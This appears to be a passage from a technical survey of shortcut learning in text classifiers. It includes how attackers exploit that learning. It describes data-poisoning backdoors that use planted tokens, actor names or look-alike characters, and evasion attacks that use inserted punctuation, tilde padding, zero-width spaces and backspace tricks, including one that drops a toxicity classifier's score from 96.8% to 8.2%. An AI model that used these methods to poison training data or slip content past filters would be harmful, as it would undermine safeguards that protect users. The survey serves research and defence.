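Suppose a vertical bar occurs 19 times in positive reviews and once in a negative one. Its weight is log(20/2), or about 2.3. If the word weights in a negative review sum to −2, the classifier gives it a 12% probability of being positive. Adding a vertical bar raises the sum to +0.3 and the probability to about 58%, which changes the label to positive. A second bar would raise the probability to 93%, because the classifier adds the weight again for each occurrence.

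Rarity does little to prevent this. A word with 1,999 positive and 199 negative occurrences has the same weight as the bar, which occurs only 20 times. Smoothing shrinks the weights of the rarest symbols, but a symbol that occurs three times, always in positive reviews, still gets a weight of log 4, about 1.4.

Nor is the problem peculiar to a crude method. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, consider an ideal classifier that reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly. They prove that a shortcut with value s shifts its log-odds by a constant,

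λ(s) = log(P(s | positive) / P(s | negative)),

on top of whatever the relevant content of the text justifies. The proof assumes that the shortcut and the relevant content are unrelated among texts with the same label. Apart from the smoothing, λ is the naive Bayes weight. As long as new texts resemble the training data, a classifier that uses the bar makes better predictions than one that ignores it. Its predictions get worse only when the association changes, or when someone types the bar on purpose.

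### Why gradient training favours simple, consistent features

A neural network learns its weights through repeated small corrections rather than by counting. The simplest case is a classifier with one weight per token, all starting at zero. After each training text, the procedure adds a small multiple of y − p to the weight of every token in that text, where y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and p is the probability the classifier assigned to "positive".

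At the start, p is 0.5 for every text, so each positive text raises the weights of its tokens by 0.5 units and each negative text lowers them by 0.5. The bar appears in 19 positive texts and one negative text, so its weight rises by 9 units (19 × 0.5 − 0.5). The weight of a word like "moving", with 12 positive and 8 negative texts, rises by only 2, because most of its corrections cancel out. The bar is the more consistent feature, so its weight grows four and a half times as fast.

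The faster feature then slows the learning of the others. Once the bar's weight reaches 2.3, the bar alone raises a positive text's predicted probability of being positive to 0.91. The remaining error is 0.09 instead of 0.5, so every other token in that text gets less than a fifth of its original weight update. This effect is called gradient starvation, and it only affects texts that contain the bar. If only 20 reviews in 10,000 do, the classifier still learns about sentiment from the other 9,980, so it performs well in general but also learns one bad rule.

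If the bar occurs only in positive texts, every correction increases its weight. The weight keeps growing until training stops or a penalty on large weights offsets the increases.

Deep networks give simple features a further advantage. Before the output layer can use a negation, earlier layers must combine "not" with the word it reverses. A stray symbol enters the network as the same vector every time and needs no combining. Pretraining narrows this gap, since a pretrained model already represents many combinations, but the symbol remains easy to use. The tendency to learn such easily computed features first is called simplicity bias. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Hermann and colleagues that describes the pull of a shortcut in terms of how well it predicts the label and how available it is to the model.

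### Actor names planted in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in IMDb reviews, fine-tuned GPT-2 on them and traced the shortcut through the model. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. In one of the four pairings, these were Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, an arbitrary choice. The researchers used software to find the names already in the reviews, replaced them with others of the same gender, and cut each review to two sentences.

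The training set had 24,862 reviews, and in the main experiment each planted actor appeared in 72 of them. The researchers then tested the classifiers on about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions. The table gives the average accuracy over the four pairings.

| Test reviews | With the "positive" actor | With the original actor | With the "negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
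| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on average when a name pointed to the wrong label. It rose when the name pointed to the right one, which is how a shortcut improves scores on familiar data.

Eshuijs and colleagues give the frequency of the planted names as both 0.3% and 0.03%. The first figure is correct, since 72 of 24,862 is 0.29%. They also varied the frequency, and their appendix lists the results for each model. The next table averages those results for negative reviews and rounds the number of training reviews.

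| Frequency of each actor | Training reviews | Accuracy, original actor | Accuracy, "positive" actor | Drop in the four models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 75.5% | 74.8% | −2 to 6 |
| 0.03% | 7 | 74.9% | 73.2% | −1 to 7 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0 to 16 |
| 0.3% | 72 | 69.9% | 33.4% | 24 to 51 |
| 1% | 250 | 76.8% | 3.6% | 68 to 82 |

At 0.1%, the average combines two models that lost about 15 points with two that lost less than one. A couple of dozen examples can therefore be enough for a model to learn the shortcut, but it depends on the actors and the training run. At 1%, the models misclassified nearly all reviews with a misleading name. Eshuijs and colleagues write that they misclassified all of them, but their table shows that between 1% and 7% of the negative ones still got the right label.

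The association doesn't have to be perfect either. With each actor appearing at a rate of 0.1%, the researchers let some appearances fall in the opposite class. Misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 points when only 80% of appearances were in the expected class. Naive Bayes would predict a weaker effect when the association is imperfect, because the weight falls from log 25, or 3.2, for 24 appearances all in one class to log(20/6), or 1.2, for a split of 19 to 5.

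A name is a large part of a two-sentence excerpt. A full review contains more evidence about the film, so the same 72 names might have less effect there.

### Where the shortcut sits in the model

Each layer of GPT-2 has several attention *heads*, each of which moves information between positions according to its own attention weights. A small network called an MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to look for the components that carry the shortcut. They ran the model on a review containing the "negative" actor's name, and again with that name replaced by a random one of the same length. They then copied one component's output from one run into the other and measured how much the gap between the two labels' logits changed.

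A few attention heads in the last two layers had most of the direct effect, and one in the final layer had the largest. These heads attended more to the planted name than to random names, and the information they copied from the name's position already favoured one label. The most important earlier component was the first layer's MLP. The researchers interpret this to mean that the MLPs look up features associated with the name, and the late heads pass the result on as evidence for a label.

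Although these heads are late in the network, the label information they take from a name is fixed early in the text, at the name itself. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector at the name contains no information about the words after it. If a reviewer writes that a film with Morgan Freeman sent her to sleep, the heads still take the same evidence for a label from his name as they would if the sentence ended differently.

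To check the explanation, the researchers put a random name in each review and patched in only this circuit's activations from the run with the "negative" actor. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 19.5 points with the actor's real name and by 11.0 with the patched circuit, or 57% of the full effect. On negative reviews, the circuit reproduced 69% of the increase in accuracy. The rest of the effect must run through other parts of the model. When the planted names were rarer, more components took part and the most important head no longer distinguished the planted name from a random one, so rare shortcuts may be the hardest to locate this way.

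The researchers turned the result into a detection method, *head-based token attribution*. It selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label. For each input token, it multiplies the attention a head gives the token by how far copying that token would shift the head's output towards a label, and adds up the products. The method needs one pass through the model, whereas LIME, a common method that repeatedly deletes words and observes the prediction, needs at least a thousand. Both methods separated planted names from random ones well, but head-based attribution left a wider gap between the scores, making a threshold easier to set. In reviews without planted names, head-based attribution gave a high score to the "10" in "4/10", one of the rating shortcuts that reading and counting had already revealed in IMDb.

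Switching off the selected heads cut the average damage caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than one point. Positive reviews with the "negative" actor recovered almost fully, but negative reviews with the "positive" actor remained 11 points below normal. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only names, in one small model, and they warn that later heads can compensate for those switched off.

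### Injected tokens and low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every weight in a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of memory, so many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that an input vector x produces Wx + BAx. The *rank* r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 768 by 768 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers, compared with 98,304 for LoRA at rank 64 and 1,536 at rank 1. At rank 1, the correction computes a single number from the input, multiplies one fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the output.

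In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how classifiers trained this way respond to planted tokens. They describe five models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Their four datasets were film reviews, financial news, common-sense questions and biographies labelled by occupation. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into the training texts of one class and left the labels unchanged. The dates were random, so a classifier had to learn to associate the class with any date rather than with one particular string.

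In one experiment, researchers planted a single date in each training text of one class. They then added a date to all 25,000 test texts, whatever their true label. The classifier assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had contained dates in training, whereas a model trained without the planted dates had assigned 14,003 texts to that class. When the researchers planted dates in the other class instead, the classifier assigned 24,488 texts to that class.

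In that experiment, every training text of the chosen class contained a date. The date separated the two classes perfectly, so a classifier could label all the training texts correctly without learning anything about their content. The count therefore shows how heavily a classifier can come to rely on a perfect shortcut, but not what effect a date would have if it appeared in only a small share of the texts. However, near-perfect artefacts do occur in real datasets, such as the Reuters tags in ISOT and the double spaces in the arXiv benchmarks.

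The other experiments mostly planted tokens in half the texts of a class. Here the researchers report a different measure. They subtract the accuracy on clean texts from the accuracy on test texts with the token planted as in training. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for one model with 335 million parameters on film reviews.

| Planted item | Amount per text | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
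|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML tag | one | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Country | one | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Date | one | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| HTML tags | 10% of tokens | 9.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Countries | 10% of tokens | 8.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Dates | 10% of tokens | 11.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

With light planting, a higher rank widened the gap for tags and countries but not for dates, while with heavy planting it narrowed the gap. Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a low rank limits how well a model can memorise a faint signal, while a high rank lets it learn the task alongside a strong one. On the common-sense questions, however, a higher rank widened the gap even with heavy planting, from 4.6 points at rank 1 to 8.8 at rank 64 for a model with 3 billion parameters.

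The gap is also an imperfect measure of how much a classifier relies on the token. In these test sets the token still goes with the right label, so it can raise accuracy only on texts that the classifier would otherwise get wrong. A classifier that makes few mistakes on clean reviews therefore has a small gap however much it relies on the token. Higher ranks and longer training generally produce better classifiers, and longer training cut the smallest model's gap at rank 1 from 20.1 to 5.3 points. The gap may therefore have narrowed under heavy planting because there were fewer errors for the token to correct, rather than because the classifier relied on it less. The widening under light planting is more convincing evidence of greater reliance, since accuracy on clean texts stayed mostly flat in the one model for which the researchers plotted it.

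Ordinary fine-tuning had the same weakness as LoRA, the method named in the paper's title. When all weights were trainable, the gap on film reviews ranged from 1.5 to 14.8 points across five models. Size did not reliably protect a model either. One with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points under heavy planting. The researchers also propose treating a drop in attention entropy as a warning sign. They tried grammar checkers and paraphrasing as filters, with mixed success.

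Restricting training further may reduce reliance on shortcuts. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of how well language models simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation, includes a side test on shortcuts. Removing a shortcut almost never changed the label when only the output head was trained. After full fine-tuning, it changed the label somewhat more often, in up to 11% of examples for one model. This fits the idea that a model with more adjustable weights has more ways to pick up a shortcut, but the low rates could also mean that the shortcuts in that dataset were weak.

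### Accidental and deliberate planting

Training changes the weights in the same way whether a web template left a date behind or an attacker inserted it, provided the date appears equally often with each label. Mateos Salles and colleagues planted such a pattern deliberately, and they name leftover markup, templated prompts and metadata as accidental sources of it.

Accidental and planted artefacts differ in how the symbol is chosen and who knows about it. A collection error produces an arbitrary artefact, often an impure one. An attacker can choose a symbol that is rare elsewhere, place it in only one class and keep it for later use. The labels can all stay correct, as they did in both planting experiments, so checking them will reveal nothing wrong. The evidence from actor names suggests that someone who can contribute 72 reviews to a collection of 25,000 might be able to install a usable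 trigger.

Natural artefacts can also be much more common than any planted symbol and have a smaller effect on each text. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten candidate shortcuts in MultiNLI by measuring how the prediction changed when each was removed from a text. The strongest was an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis, which occurs in 88.5% of training examples. Removing it lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 15 points on average. Both BERT and RoBERTa relied on six of the features, and BERT alone relied on three more. Architecture and pretraining therefore affect which regularities become decision rules, even when models are fine-tuned on the same data.

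### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Most classifiers in this field are *discriminative*, meaning they learn the probability of a label given the text. Naive Bayes is *generative*, meaning it learns how probable a text is under each label and picks the label that makes the text most probable. A language model can do the same if developers put the label in front of each training text. To classify a new text, the developers compute its probability after each possible label.

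Some researchers argue that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts because they have to account for the whole input instead of a few convenient clues. Kasa and colleagues point out that most of the evidence comes from images, and that many comparisons also changed the architecture. They began with artificial data containing one genuine feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and some noise. They trained two networks, with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters, on this data using the same procedure. The discriminative network mostly followed the genuine feature. The generative one favoured the majority pattern, did worse on the examples where shortcut and label disagreed, and fell almost to chance as the researchers added noise. Two small transformers gave the same result.

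One test on real language used film-review sentences that a language model had rewritten so that positive ones mostly used Gen Z slang and negative ones mostly imitated Shakespeare. With a 90% association between style and sentiment in training, worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of style and sentiment a model handles worst, was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative GPT-2. Both models still had an overall accuracy of about 90%. That figure was presumably measured on texts that kept the training pattern, because a score of zero on one of four equally common combinations would limit the average to 75%.

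Generative GPT-2 also had a lower worst-group accuracy than BERT on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of religion, race or gender correlate with the toxic label. The smallest version of GPT-2 misclassified every comment in its worst group. BERT and GPT-2 differ in other ways too, so the artificial data are stronger evidence that the generative approach itself causes the problem. According to Kasa and colleagues, a generative classifier must model everything that correlates with a label, including the shortcut, while a discriminative classifier can ignore features it doesn't need. Naive Bayes, for example, is generative and assigns a weight to every symbol it has counted.

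In a compromise that did better, GPT-2 learned to predict each text followed by its label, then classified new texts by predicting only the label. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose to 53% and 54% in the two larger versions trained from scratch. But learning to predict the text does not itself protect against shortcuts. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to tell biographies of attorneys from those of paralegals, using data where gender matched occupation 95% of the time. They then tested the models with the association reversed. Before fine-tuning, the models ranked an attorney and a paralegal in the right order 76% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 38% for models trained only on the labels and 27% for models trained on the text as well, both worse than guessing. Training on data with a balanced gender ratio gave about 94%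 with both methods, so the models could learn the task without the shortcut.

### Shortcuts learned from prompts

Shortcuts also appear when a language model classifies from examples in its prompt. The model's weights don't change in this setting, so the explanation based on accumulated gradient updates doesn't apply.

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models, with up to 13 billion parameters. They added a trigger to the prompt's examples of one label and to test texts with the other label. The trigger was a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." The largest model's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 96% to 75% with the word and to 62% with the sentence. The larger GPT-2 model's accuracy on another review dataset fell from 63% to 22%, far below chance. Adding the trigger only to the prompt or only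 to the test texts made little difference, so the models must have learned the link between trigger and label from the examples. Symbols such as "*" and "&" worked about as well as words, and better in the smallest model.

Two of the findings don't fit the idea that models simply count evidence. In prompts with eight examples, putting a trigger in one example did more damage than putting it in four. Tang and colleagues also report that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. Their results for film reviews support this, but on product reviews the sentence trigger hurt the largest OPT model least.

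Developers can train a model to resist spurious features. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) found that models conventionally trained to learn from examples in their input are susceptible to these features. Training on many artificial tasks with different spurious features produced a model that also worked on new tasks, provided that their data arose in a similar way.

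More recent work looks at the labels in the prompt instead of symbols in the text. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters on prompts in which all eight examples had the same label, such as "cat". The models recognised a description of a dog at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were nonsense words like "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

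Whether this is a shortcut is debatable, since someone shown eight examples that all say "cat" might reasonably conclude that "cat" is the expected answer. But the internal process resembles the one in the actor-name study. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, and the upper layers then replaced it with the label from the prompt. The effect was weaker, with a gap of 18 points, when Liu prompted an instruction-tuned Llama model in the chat format it was trained for, though this varied between model families. Liu did not plant symbols in the texts, so the experiments do not show how strongly these newer models would respond to a stray character in a prompt's examples.

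## How rare symbols and punctuation change a prediction

The apostrophe inside "without" may have turned the film review positive because the classifier had learned to associate apostrophes with positive reviews, or only because it broke up the word. Balancing the apostrophes in the training data would remove a learned association, but it would not stop an attacker from breaking up words.

### One symbol, two effects

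The two effects are easy to separate in a classifier that adds up weights, such as naive Bayes. In a negative review, "dull" might contribute −2.5 to the log-odds of the positive label and the other words +0.5. The sum is −2.0, so the classifier gives the review a 12% probability of being positive. In a positive review, "moving" might contribute +2.5 and the other words −0.5, which gives a sum of +2.0 and a probability of 88%.

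Suppose a vertical bar has a learned weight of +1.5, a hyphen has a weight of zero, and the classifier no longer recognizes a word with either symbol inside it. The table gives the probability of the positive label after each edit at the key word, "dull" or "moving".

| Edit | Negative review | Positive review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 88% |
| Hyphen beside the word | 12% | 88% |
| Hyphen inside the word | 62% | 38% |
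| Bar beside the word | 38% | 97% |
| Bar inside the word | 88% | 73% |

The bar raises the log-odds of a positive label by 1.5 in both reviews, wherever it is placed. Breaking the key word pushes each review away from its correct label. When the bar is inside the word, the two effects therefore add up in the negative review and oppose each other in the positive one. If an attack only inserts symbols into words, its success rate combines both effects and doesn't show how much each contributed.

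Breaking a word removes only that word's evidence, so a review with ten damning phrases is still classified as negative after losing one. A symbol that itself counts as evidence has no such limit in this classifier, because the writer can add more evidence by repeating it.

The two effects are somewhat harder to separate in transformers. When an apostrophe splits "without", BERT still receives the fragments, which have their own embeddings, and a fragment may happen to favour one label. But one effect still depends on which symbol the writer adds, while the other depends on which word the symbol splits.

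### How a rare symbol becomes evidence

Common punctuation marks appear in thousands of texts, so chance imbalances between the classes mostly even out. Rare symbols appear in too few texts for this to happen. If a symbol occurs in five texts and the two classes are equally large, each of the other four texts has a one-in-two chance of matching the first one's label, so the probability that all five share a label is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Among 2,000 such symbols, about 125 would predict the label perfectly in the training data, even if the data was collected without mistakes. About 625 more would split four to one between the classes.

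Few datasets contain 2,000 different punctuation marks, but the same calculation applies to every rare token, including emoji, foreign letters and fragments of web addresses. The five texts are also not always independent. A single reviewer who likes most films and ends every review with the same decorative symbol can make that symbol a perfect predictor, so the real number may well be higher than 125.

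Some types of classifier learn chance links between a rare symbol and a label more readily than others. If a symbol appears in five positive examples and no negative ones, naive Bayes gives it a weight of log 6, about 1.8. A fine-tuned transformer seems less likely to learn such a link. When actor names were planted in reviews, GPT-2 learned little from two or seven reviews per name, and 24 were enough in only two of four models.

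The probability that chance puts all 24 texts in the same class is 1 in 8.4 million. But the planted names still did some damage when only about 19 of the 24 appearances had the expected label. A split at least that uneven has a probability of 0.7%, or about 13 symbols in 2,000. Chance alone can therefore plausibly give a transformer a few weak shortcuts, but a strong one more likely comes from how people collected the data.

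If a symbol appears more often with one label in the training data only by chance, it does not help the classifier on held-out texts, where it is equally likely to appear with either label. In the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, such a symbol is an overfitting feature rather than a shortcut. The distinction matters little to an attacker, because the attack depends only on what the classifier has learned.

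BERT uses the same unknown token for every word it cannot match, so chance imbalances between labels in the use of hundreds of separate symbols largely cancel out. But if enthusiastic reviewers systematically use more symbols that the vocabulary lacks, the unknown token becomes evidence for the positive label. An attacker can then produce that token with any symbol outside the vocabulary, even one that never appeared in the training data.

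Someone who can contribute training texts can create a shortcut deliberately. In *Punctuation Matters!*, Sheng and colleagues (2023) use punctuation marks as triggers for a backdoor attack. They reason that punctuation usually has little influence on meaning and that people hardly notice when it is odd. Poisoned training data can lead a classifier to associate even a common mark with a class.

### Special symbols that push a text towards one class

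In *Special Symbol Attacks On NLP Systems*, Formento, Ng and Foo (2021) built an attack from symbols that mean nothing to a human reader but carry information about the label. They report that inserting these symbols into a sentence can push the prediction in a particular direction.

TextFooler is an attack program that replaces words with synonyms until the label changes. Combining it with the symbols improved its results on all the main measures, both on three sentiment tasks and on fake-news detection. This is probably because the symbols bring the text closer to the boundary between the labels, so TextFooler has to replace fewer words.

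Wang, Du and colleagues describe the method in *Punctuation-level Attack* (2023) as adding fifty tildes after the text. Formento and colleagues, in their 2023 punctuation study, say that the effective symbols are specific to a model and can be used "as padding" to attack classifiers with two labels. Padding here means filler that the attention mask does not hide from the model.

A row of tildes after the last word leaves every word intact, so its effect cannot come from breaking words. The attacker doesn't need to know which words a prediction depends on, but does need to know which class each symbol favours, because a symbol that favours "positive" is useless for making a positive review look negative. The symbols differ between models, which also fits the idea of learned coincidences, since each model has its own tokeniser and training run.

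Repetition may explain why a weak association is enough to change a prediction. Suppose a symbol occurs 209 times in positive texts and 189 times in negative ones. With add-one smoothing, its naive Bayes weight is log(210/190), or about 0.1, which few auditors would notice. Fifty copies add 5 to the score, enough to turn the negative review in the earlier example, which scored −2.0, positive.

A transformer doesn't add up copies this simply, and fifty extra tokens also lengthen the text, which can itself change a prediction. Testing fifty copies of each of several other symbols controls for length. If the tildes lead to one label and the other symbols don't, length is not the cause.

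### Breaking the words that carry the evidence

In a 2023 study, Formento and colleagues targeted individual words instead. They attacked four transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT) and two older kinds of network, a CNN and an LSTM. The five datasets were short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the inference datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, QNLI (whether a passage contains the answer to a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). They tested only BERT on all five, and tested the CNN and LSTM only on the film reviews.

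In the main version, the attacker can see the classifier's logits but not its weights. The attack has three steps:

1. Delete each word in turn, measure how much the logit changes, and rank the words by the size of the change.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and try a hyphen and an apostrophe at every position inside it. Skip one-letter words and a fixed list of very common ones.
3. Keep the version that hurts the correct label most, then go on to the next word until the label changes or the words run out.

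Each word gets at most one mark. On 500 film reviews, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 83.8% to 17.4%, reversing its label on 332 of the 419 reviews it had classified correctly. The attack took about 75 queries per review and changed 18% of the words, or three to four words in a review of average length.

The next table compares BERT's accuracy under this attack with its accuracy under two others. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps letters, and TextFooler replaces words with synonyms.

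| Dataset | No attack | Letter edits | Hyphens and apostrophes | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.8% | 43.2% | 17.4% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 15.6% | 9.6% | 12.2% |
| SNLI | 91.2% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| QNLI | 91.2% | 30.8% | 24.4% | 22.6% |
| QQP | 90.4% | 46.8% | 45.2% | 42.2% |

The punctuation attack lowered accuracy more than letter edits on all five datasets, but it also searched more thoroughly. It tried every position in a word, whereas DeepWordBug, the letter-edit attack, tried four random edits. On film reviews it used 75 queries against DeepWordBug's 36. When the researchers allowed only one apostrophe per word, at a random position, BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 33.8%, compared with 13.4% under letter edits. This comparison favours letter edits, which had four candidates per word instead of one. Much of the punctuation attack's advantage in the table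 may therefore come from the search rather than from the punctuation.

Synonym substitution lowered accuracy more than punctuation did on three of the datasets, but TextFooler, the synonym attack, needed roughly one and a half to two times as many queries. It also changed the meaning of the texts, for example by turning "sick and demented humor" into "psychopathic and coot humor". Punctuation worked better when the attacker could make only a few queries or had few synonyms to choose from. Combining the two was more effective than using either alone, and reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.6% on film reviews and 3.2% on SNLI.

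Inserted apostrophes lower accuracy much more when the attack chooses the right words. In a black-box version of the attack, without access to the logits, a program inserted apostrophes into random words. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell to 77.8% when the program picked each word with a probability of 20%, and to 47.8% when the probability was 80%. The guided attack lowered accuracy much more while changing 18% of the words. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the program also applied the same probability to each gap between letters, so at the 20% setting some of the chosen words stayed intact.

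### Whether people can still read the altered text

An edit counts as a successful attack only if the correct label stays the same, and human readers have to judge whether it does. Formento and colleagues ran several reading tests, each with two reviewers. In the first, two students read 100 altered film reviews and labelled 98% of them correctly. They also judged that every altered review kept its original meaning.

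The grammar ratings from the same session are of little use. The two reviewers agreed no better than chance on the altered texts, and by the printed scores the altered texts were more grammatical than the originals, which suggests that someone swapped the two numbers.

Another pair of reviewers took a test that clinicians use to diagnose reading difficulties. They read lists of 36 single words aloud as fast as they could.

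| Version of the words | Words per minute | Misread |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87 | 0% |
| Apostrophes added | 63 | 1% |
| Mixed punctuation added | 32 | 6% |
| Letters added | 7 | 71% |

These words had many more insertions than the guided attack makes, up to one between every pair of letters, so the test exaggerates how hard an attacked review is to read. The test still supports the ranking, because the difference between apostrophes and letters is too large to be explained by the choice of two readers. Estimating the exact speeds would require a larger sample.

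The researchers also used a program that scores how similar two texts are. It gave reviews with apostrophes the maximum score of 1.0, even at the heaviest setting. The program probably ignores apostrophes, so its scores are weak evidence of what readers would notice. Formento and colleagues describe the marks as very noticeable. Punctuation therefore suits an attacker who has to get a message past an automatic filter and doesn't mind if the recipient sees some odd typing.

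### Invisible and look-alike characters

Some characters break words without visibly changing them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, and letters from different alphabets that look identical, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Spammers used such characters before researchers studied them systematically. In 2018, the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed how to handle zero-width characters in extortion emails.

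Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, sorted such edits into four kinds:

- Invisible characters, which go between the letters of a word.
- Look-alikes, which replace a letter with its double from another alphabet.
- Reorderings, which use the control characters for right-to-left scripts to display text in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it.
- Deletions, which add a letter followed by a backspace character, so that the letter never appears on the screen.

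A search program tried many combinations of edits and kept those that most reduced the model's performance. In one example, five deletions in "You are a coward and a fool" lowered a toxicity classifier's score from 96.8% to 8.2%. In another, five zero-width spaces lowered the predicted probability that "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud" contradicted each other from 99.8% to 0.3%. Boucher and colleagues report that one such edit could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three were enough to make most models useless. The systems they attacked included commercial services from Google and Microsoft.

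Attacks that insert unusual characters mostly work by removing the evidence a word gives the classifier, because models replace characters outside their dictionary with unknown tokens. Which attacks succeed depends on the tokeniser. BERT's tokeniser removes control characters, so a zero-width space never reaches the model. But this doesn't stop attacks that use a backspace to hide a letter. If "are" contains a hidden "k" followed by a backspace, the tokeniser removes the backspace and keeps the "k", so BERT receives "akre".

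A look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic letter, that makes a word unrecognisable to one classifier can lead another to predict a particular label if an attacker has planted it in that classifier's training data. Sheng and colleagues describe an earlier backdoor attack that used look-alike characters as its trigger.

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) measured a direct link between the damage and tokenisation. It attacked Laya, an open model built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. Laya reads the text together with a question and a set of named answer options, then gives each option a probability, whereas an ordinary classifier has a fixed list of labels. Language models wrote both the texts and the labels for the 566 test items.

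The table shows the share of right answers that a version of Laya fine-tuned by Khan and P lost with each edit. The model answered 87.1% of the unaltered items correctly.

| Edit | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters (wide forms used in East Asian typesetting) | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Combining accents | 12.4% |
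| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |
| Right-to-left override | 2.6% |

Across 16 kinds of edit, the loss rose closely with the increase in token count. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.96 for three versions of the model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An edit that splits words into many pieces increases the token count, whereas a right-to-left override changes how the text is displayed but leaves the tokens mostly unchanged.

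The correlation does not prove that the extra tokens cause the loss. The edits that increased the token count most also changed the most characters. Laya's input is also limited to 512 tokens, so the heaviest edits may have pushed part of a longer text past that limit. Length alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because Laya lost only 16% of its right answers when 300 words of neutral boilerplate were added after the text.

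The result fits the broken-word explanation, and Laya is much newer than the models in the 2021 and 2023 studies. It is uncertain how far the percentages apply to a classifier with fixed labels, because Laya also has to match the text with the names of its options.

### Telling the two effects apart

The first thing to check is the direction of the errors. A symbol that the classifier treats as evidence for "positive" can make it label negative reviews positive, but not the reverse, whereas a symbol that breaks up decisive words causes errors on both positive and negative reviews.

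Formento and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this check. The Rotten Tomatoes dataset has equally many positive and negative reviews, and BERT labelled 419 of the 500 sampled reviews correctly, so at least about 170 of the correct labels must have come from each class. A mark that shifted predictions only towards "positive" would not have changed the labels of the correctly labelled positive reviews, so accuracy could not have fallen below about 34%. It fell to 19.6% with apostrophes alone, and to 18.4% with commas alone or full stops alone, so each of these marks caused errors in both directions.

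Two further results suggest that it hardly matters which character breaks a word. In one comparison, researchers inserted either a punctuation mark or a letter into film reviews classified by BERT, with a limit on the share of altered words and the same number of queries. A full stop lowered accuracy 4 to 8 points more than a letter did, depending on the letter. An apostrophe lowered it 1 to 5 points more, and a hyphen was about as effective as a letter.

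Added letters have no obvious connection with sentiment, so their effect is a fair estimate of how much breaking a word changes the prediction by itself. The larger effect of punctuation marks could mean that the classifier also uses them as evidence, but a simpler explanation is that the tokeniser makes each mark a separate token. This cuts the word in two, while an added letter leaves a single misspelt word.

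At the heaviest setting of the random attack, the LSTM's accuracy was the same whether the program inserted apostrophes, commas, full stops, mixed punctuation or letters. Hyphens were the only exception, with accuracy 18 points higher. A model that replaces every unfamiliar word with one unknown token would behave this way, because it gets the same token whichever character broke the word.

Errors are harder to interpret when they all favour one label than when they go both ways. No attack in the earlier table reduced BERT's accuracy on QQP below 42%. Formento and colleagues suspect that almost any damage to the text makes matching questions look different but rarely makes different questions look the same. They did not test this, but if they are right, most of the errors on QQP are duplicates misclassified as "not a duplicate", even though no symbol counts as evidence for that label.

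The same reasoning applies to any classifier with a default label. A toxicity filter presumably labels a comment harmless when it detects no insult, so a symbol that breaks up insults will only make it miss toxic comments. A symbol that makes it label harmless comments toxic is much better evidence of a shortcut, because breaking up a word would rarely have that effect.

Putting the symbol between words instead of inside them removes most of this ambiguity. Wang, Du and colleagues added a single punctuation mark to each text, trying every available mark at every position between words. For many texts, at least one of these insertions changed the predicted label.

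| Dataset | Task | Candidates per text | At least one changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | 363 | 91% and 94% |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 958 | 47% and 48% |
| WANLI | Inference between two sentences | 1,161 | 67% and 80% |

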